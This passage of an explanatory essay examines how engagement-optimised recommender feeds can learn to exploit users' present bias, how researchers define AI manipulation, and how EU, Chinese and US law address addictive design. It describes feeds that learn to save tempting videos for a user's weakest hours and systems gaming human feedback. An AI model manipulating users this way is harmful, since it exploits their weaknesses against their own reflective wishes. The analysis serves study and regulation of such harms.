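In the earlier example, a tempting item holds a user for 10 steps and a better item holds her for 4. Suppose she accepts tempting items 20 per cent of the time at noon and 70 per cent at midnight. If she receives equally many offers at each hour, she accepts 45 per cent overall. This is above the 40 per cent threshold, so an algorithm that ignores the time of day shows her tempting items at both hours. An algorithm that learns her habits at each hour shows her better items at noon but still shows her tempting ones at midnight, when each offer produces 7 steps on average instead of 4. More accurate personalisation therefore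 improves her recommendations only at noon, when she needed no help.

A standing request could break this link by applying at night a decision the user made at noon. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for no political content after 8 p.m. For this to work, the platform has to give the request enough weight to outrank tempting items, and keep applying it after the user has forgotten making it. If the user can cancel it at midnight with one tap, it protects them little better than refusing each item would. The phone experiment dealt with this by delaying changes to people's limits until the next day.

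Standing requests can also become out of date. A user who asked for cello lessons in January may have given up the cello by June, and continuing to recommend lessons would then be a mistake. Asking her again every few weeks, during the day, would be better than treating either her first answer or her latest click as final.

Users can therefore decide what the system should aim for, and some will happily adjust the details. The system mostly has to keep to that aim itself, because the users whose recommendations most need correcting are the least able to correct them one video at a time. The evidence for this division of labour is much better for choosing topics than for limiting viewing time. The controls tested here helped people say what they wanted to watch, but there is still little evidence that they helped anyone stop watching.

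## When does influence on a biased user become manipulation, and what does the law forbid?

A feed influences a user when it offers her tempting videos at midnight, and also when it withholds them because she asked it to earlier in the day. To call the first feed manipulative and the second helpful, we need a test that distinguishes them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the definitions that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed and finds no consensus, but four recurring elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

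### Four ingredients of manipulation

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. In a causal diagram like Kasirzadeh and Evans's, the incentive appears as a path from the system's action, through the user, to its reward. An incentive alone doesn't produce manipulation, because the system may lack the data or the training to act on it.

Intent separates systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues use the word without making any claim about minds. In their sense, a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour serves its objective. They discuss Ashton's definition, which sets four conditions: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe the result, it predicts that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. Another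 way to test for intent is to change what the system's influence achieves and see whether its behaviour adapts.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. In this account, it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't.

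A system harms a user if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not acted. Judging this means comparing her with the person she would otherwise have become, whom nobody can observe. The "safe shifts" used as a training penalty have the same problem.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent covers too much. It would include a system that tries a harmful message once, while exploring at random, and never sends it again. Leaving out harm makes the definition broader still. An automated tutor that orders exercises to teach students fractions would then count as manipulative, because it deliberately changes their beliefs, as it must to be useful. But if the definition includes harm, somebody has to decide which changes in people are bad, and Carroll and colleagues expect that decision to be politically contentious for beliefs and preferences.

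### Autoplay, weak hours and a walking app

Autoplay involves little learning, so the relevant incentive and intent belong to the company, which switched it on because it made sessions longer. In the two-self model, the harm depends on how moreish the feed is. Autoplay is hardly covert, since the user can see the next video start. If she never agreed to it, it would count as coercion under the account above, but Carroll and colleagues also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and she can still close the app. Autoplay works through inertia, and none of the three labels fits it well.

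Suppose a feed has learned that one user accepts tempting items far more often at midnight than at noon, so it saves them for midnight. Under Ashton's four conditions, the feed intends her to watch more, because it could have shown her something else, it records how long she watches, it predicts the extra viewing, and its reward rises when she watches more. It does not intend her to lose sleep or regret the evening, because it neither observes these results nor gains from them. Even a myopic policy meets the conditions, since the reward arrives at once.

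She probably knows that the feed is personalised but not that it has learned when she gives in. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether influence is covert only if the user is unaware of the system's existence, its training or how it decides. Not knowing how it decides seems the most important here, because it stops her from preparing for midnight. If she would also judge at noon that the extra viewing was not worth it, this feed has all four ingredients and is the clearest case of manipulation among the three.

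The third case is a health app that has learned which wording gets a user to walk. "You are about to lose your ten-day streak" works better on her than "A walk would do you good", because she weighs losses more heavily than gains. The app has an incentive and, by Ashton's conditions, an intent. The walk probably does her good. Carroll and colleagues compare such cases to making organ donation the default, which greatly increases registrations because people tend to keep the default. Some philosophers would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm.

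Whether a message persuades or manipulates a user can depend on what she agreed to. If she asked a fitness app at the start to choose whatever wording would get her moving, she accepted the influence in advance, and the message is persuasion. If she only wanted the app to count her steps, the same message may be manipulation, even if it leads to the same walk. A recommendation policy can't infer from her behaviour which of these she agreed to.

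Telling people about the influence may not be enough to protect them, however. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers about sponsored books, those readers knew more about what the assistant was doing, but it steered them about as effectively as it steered readers who had not been warned.

### Does the reflective self deserve the last word?

Calling the midnight feed harmful and the walking app helpful assumes that what a person thinks on reflection should prevail over what she does when tempted. Thaler and Sunstein (2008) defend this assumption in *Nudge*. They would let planners steer people towards what those people would judge best for themselves, as long as every option stays open and costs about the same as before. Their main argument is that someone has to arrange the choices anyway. A cafeteria must put some dish first, and that dish will sell better, so the manager may as well choose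 one that customers will be glad to have eaten. The argument applies even more strongly to a recommender, which can't show anything without ranking it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that this argument assumes a person is a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so that a planner who corrects for the faults will find out what the agent really wants. Suppose a customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. The planner assumes that the position leads him into error and that he truly prefers one of the two. But psychology gives no reason to think he has a preference between them that is independent of how they are presented, so there may be no true preference for the planner to find.

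In *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden (2018) goes further and sees no reason why a person's reflective views, even if she has them, should override her other desires. She can resolve on Monday to eat less cake, eat some on Friday, and regard both as her own choices. Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people to get what they want and are willing to pay for, including opportunities to act against an earlier plan.

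A third objection, made in *Escaping Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2020), is that a planner would need to know how strong each person's biases are, how they interact, and what the person already does about them. For example, someone who watches videos too late at night might solve most of the problem by leaving her phone in the kitchen. If an app then limited her daytime viewing to make up for the late nights, it would correct for the same bias twice.

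Sunstein (2018) answers the first objection in *"Better Off, as Judged by Themselves"* by pointing out that people often have a clear preference beforehand. A driver who uses satellite navigation has already chosen where to go, so we can call a wrong turn a mistake without a theory of his inner self. People with self-control problems often say that they have them and want help.

The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports Sunstein on this point. Most participants set time limits when the researchers offered them, so no planner had to guess what they wanted. But Sugden does not object to limits that people choose for themselves, since people may want a tool that restricts their own choices and be willing to pay for it. Sunstein and Sugden disagree about users who never asked for limits, many of whom may be content with how they use their phones.

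The objections also count against engagement ranking. Ranking by clicks is not neutral, because it gives a user's choice at midnight as much weight as her choice at noon, and more if she watches longer at midnight. Sugden's argument undermines the claim that behaviour reveals a true self as much as it undermines the claim that reflection reveals one. The argument is strongest against a system that tries to infer from logs what the user would want on reflection, since a bias and a preference may look the same there, and weakest against a system that asks the user what she wants and does it.

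### A budget for influence

Some researchers would limit how much a system may change people, whatever the direction. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat preferences as layered: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and broad values. The layers can conflict, and they change over time, partly through use of a system. Kanwal and Tran accept that it is unclear which layer should have authority, so they propose constraints on any policy, including an influence budget.

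The budget compares the user's preferences, θ, under the platform's policy π with what they would be under a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub>. The gap at time *t* is the distance *d* between the two averages:

$$\Delta(t)=d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr)$$

A policy is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{at every step}$$

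Suppose we measure a user's taste for sport on a scale from −1 to 1, with the budget *B* set at 3 and the cap δ<sub>max</sub> at 0.2. Each day, the feed moves her taste 0.02 further above what it would have been. By day 10, the gap has reached the cap and the feed has used 1.1 of the budget. If the feed then holds her taste where it is, each day uses another 0.2. By day 19 it has used 2.9, and after that it has to let nearly all of the change disappear.

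This may be the right result for a taste she never wanted, but it would be the same for one she is glad to have acquired. The distance also ignores the direction of change, so weaning someone off compulsive use takes up as much of the budget as getting her hooked. Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem. They say a baseline of minimal intervention is suitable for preventing manipulation, but not for cases where the user's existing path is harmful, such as addiction. They suggest different baselines for different settings, such as a human tutor for an educational system.

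The formulas also have two problems. First, Kanwal and Tran introduce the cap δ<sub>max</sub> to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a feed could move her by the full 0.2 on the first day. Second, comparing averages can hide large effects. If a feed is equally likely to leave her taste at 0.8 or at −0.8, and the baseline would leave it at 0, the averages match and the feed appears to have no influence. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would fix this.

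Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how much regret the user may feel when she looks back on the whole period. She makes that judgement at the end, after the system has influenced her. A feed that turned her into a conspiracy theorist would pass if she were content with the result, so the influence budget is needed as well. A further constraint forbids the system from worsening factual errors that shape what she wants, which would rule out some of these cases.

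Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They don't say how to set *B*, choose the baseline or measure θ, and a platform would have to decide all three before it could apply the budget. They also distinguish two sources of influence, the policy's choices (such as the next video) and the designers' arrangement of the interaction (such as autoplay). This distinction is already useful, because a regulator can inspect an arrangement by opening the app but needs data from inside the company to find a learned pattern like the weak hours.

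As a simpler check, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, give weight to the answer, and ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. They add that a platform's interests conflict directly with some of the likely answers.

### Must anyone have intended it?

Laws against manipulation have mostly dealt with human manipulators, whose intentions a court can examine. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws on deceptive trading don't require intent either, but courts still treat it as key evidence, and there is little precedent on what intent means for an algorithm. Personalisation also makes it hard for a court to judge how a reasonable person would have reacted to a message, because only one person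 received it, at one moment.

The table shows how the main rules on biased users deal with this.

| Rule | Practice it reaches | What an authority or claimant must show | Is a bias learned without intent covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorted behaviour, a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and actual or likely significant harm | Yes, according to the Commission's guidelines |
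| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | Yes, but only for those vulnerabilities |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceptive or manipulative interfaces on online platforms | That the interface deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs free choice | Yes, if it works through the interface |
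| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Risks from the design of very large platforms, including their recommenders | A poor risk assessment or inadequate countermeasures | Yes |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Autoplay and other listed features | Foreseeable compulsive or excessive use, and no effective off switch | Yes, for the listed features |
| China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | Models that induce addiction or excessive spending | That the model does so | The text does not require intent |
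| New York and California laws on addictive feeds | Personalised feeds for minors without parental consent | That the feed is personalised and the user is a minor | Yes, because intent is irrelevant |
| Negligence law in California | Careless product design | Lack of reasonable care that was a substantial factor in the harm | Yes, if the company should have foreseen it |

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Under the European Commission's guidelines from the same month, these can include techniques that a system learns from its training data, or by gaming the human feedback it trains on, without its provider having planned this. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts ultimately decide what the Act means, but the Act's preamble supports them: the provider need not have intended significant harm, and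 harm can build up over time.

Significant harm is harder to prove. In the phone experiment, overuse cost the average participant only cents a day, which a court is unlikely to find significant. A case would be stronger for the minority who lost far more time than the average. Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't help most of them, since it protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their circumstances. Present bias affects almost everyone, so it isn't among the vulnerabilities listed. The preamble also exempts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws.

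### TikTok and the duty to look for harm

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms, and requires the largest to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. To prove a breach, an authority need only show that the explanation or the option is missing, but neither duty changes the feed that most people see by default. A stronger duty requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their own design creates, including risks to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them, so a company can break the law by failing to look for harm.

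The Commission has used this duty against TikTok twice in 2026. In February, it preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender broke the Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's argument that constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission also criticised TikTok's assessment of its own risks. According to *ЕК*, a Bulgarian news report by БНТ Новини, TikTok had disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Those figures would help show whether the feed has learned at what times its users are least able to resist it.

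TikTok already had screen-time tools and parental controls, but the Commission thought they did little because people could easily dismiss or overlook them. It said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* puts the possible fine at up to 6 per cent of annual revenue. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

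The second set of findings, in November, concerns the recommender itself. The more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how this can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Loupia (2026) explains in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that a user can press "Not interested" under a weight-loss video and still receive others on the same subject.

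Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram in July. Neither set of findings is a final decision, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond.

The evidence supports action under the Digital Services Act better than under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because the link between engagement ranking and overuse is still unproven. An authority using the AI Act would have to show that a particular technique distorted people's decisions, whereas under the Digital Services Act it can show that a serious risk was plausible and that the company failed to investigate it. However, a platform can comply with the Digital Services Act through careful assessments and moderate countermeasures even if some harm remains. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead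 to Real Social Media*, therefore wants binding design rules, so that regulators stop "tinkering around the edges".

### An off switch for addictive features

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed such rules in the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply a year after coming into force.

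The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close a gap in existing law. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating people through their interfaces, but it does not apply to practices that the EU's older consumer and data protection laws already cover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the new act would extend a similar ban to every trader with an online interface. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others had argued in the public consultation that existing law already dealt with these harms.

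A separate provision deals with addictive design. It covers any digital product whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be expected to. The trader would have to let users switch off four kinds of feature, individually or together:

- autoplay and continuous content without effective pauses
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards or penalties that depend on how often someone uses the product
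- features that simulate a personal relationship to keep people engaged, as some chatbots do.

An authority would not have to prove that any of these features had distorted a consumer's decision. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* adds that the proposal doesn't define compulsive use, but that a company's own data may settle the question. A company that tested and refined a feature to increase the time people spend will struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the effect. If an optimiser found a bias by itself, the test results would still show the extra time, even if nobody knew the cause.

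Of the three earlier cases, the list covers autoplay and streaks but not ranking. It includes streaks even in fitness trackers, so the walking app would need an off switch if its design could foreseeably encourage excessive use. A feed that saves its most tempting videos for a user's weak hours would have to let her turn off the continuous stream and the notification that calls her back, but not the learned timing of the videos. The general ban on manipulative interfaces might cover that timing if a court counted ranking as part of the interface. For the largest platforms, the timing would also fall under the duty to assess risks.

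Critics mostly object to the switch. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, complains that it puts all the responsibility on users while the apps' design undermines their choice. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly asks for them. The European consumer organisation BEUC made a similar demand before the proposal appeared. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it asks that companies disable addictive design by default and have to prove compliance when consumers report a problem.

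The evidence on controls supports the critics. Few people in the phone experiment had found a limit-setting tool on their own, but most used one when the researchers offered it. An off switch in a settings menu is more like a tool that people have to find. Making "off" the default would reach nearly everyone and still let them choose, so it is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. Like many nudges, it relies on status quo bias. Sugden's objection applies to it, but no more than to the present default, which uses the same bias in the platform's favour.

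The Commission's separate proposal for an EU KIDS Act, from September 2026, would go further and ban these features for minors on social networks, video platforms and companion chatbots, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026).

### Rules in China and the United States

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022. Its rules require companies to review their models regularly and forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and services must not push content that could lead minors into internet addiction. The rules apply to what a model does, regardless of why, so they plainly cover a system that learned by itself to exploit a bias. But they don't define addiction or specify how to prove it, which leaves regulators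 wide discretion. The maximum fine under these rules is 100,000 yuan, or about 14,000 dollars, although regulators can also order a service to temporarily stop publishing new content.

New York and California avoid the problem of proof by defining an addictive feed by the data it uses. Under laws both states passed in 2024, a feed is addictive if it selects or ranks content using information about the user or her device, with exceptions such as content from accounts she has chosen to follow. Companies need a parent's consent to provide one to a minor. Both laws also restrict notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., when present bias probably harms sleep most.

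These laws don't require proof that a given feed is addictive or was meant to be. That makes them simple, but they fit the harm poorly. They treat a feed that recommends cello videos because a teenager loves the cello the same as one that exploits the hours when her self-control is weakest, yet their definition of an addictive feed excludes an endless chronological feed with autoplay. They also don't protect adults. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules, which she published in draft in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law, which had been challenged on free-speech grounds.

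Free speech remains the main legal obstacle to regulating recommenders in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. But the Court expressly left open whether this is also true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A recommender that only maximises engagement may therefore have weaker protection than one that applies editorial judgement, because the company isn't expressing a message through it.

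Juries have begun to decide cases about platform design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube heavily since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay the larger share. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge let the jury consider features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, but not harm from other users' posts, because federal law largely shields platforms from liability for that content. In the same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, in a case mainly about misleading the public on children's safety.

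The verdict in Los Angeles decided one woman's claim and doesn't bind other courts, and both companies disputed it. For negligence, the jury had to find that the companies had failed to take reasonable care and that this was a substantial factor in her harm, but not that they had intended to addict anyone. Punitive damages under California law also require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A company might avoid both negligence liability and punitive damages if it had no reason to suspect what its algorithm had learned, but could face both if its own research had shown that a feature was keeping teenagers awake and it left the feature running.
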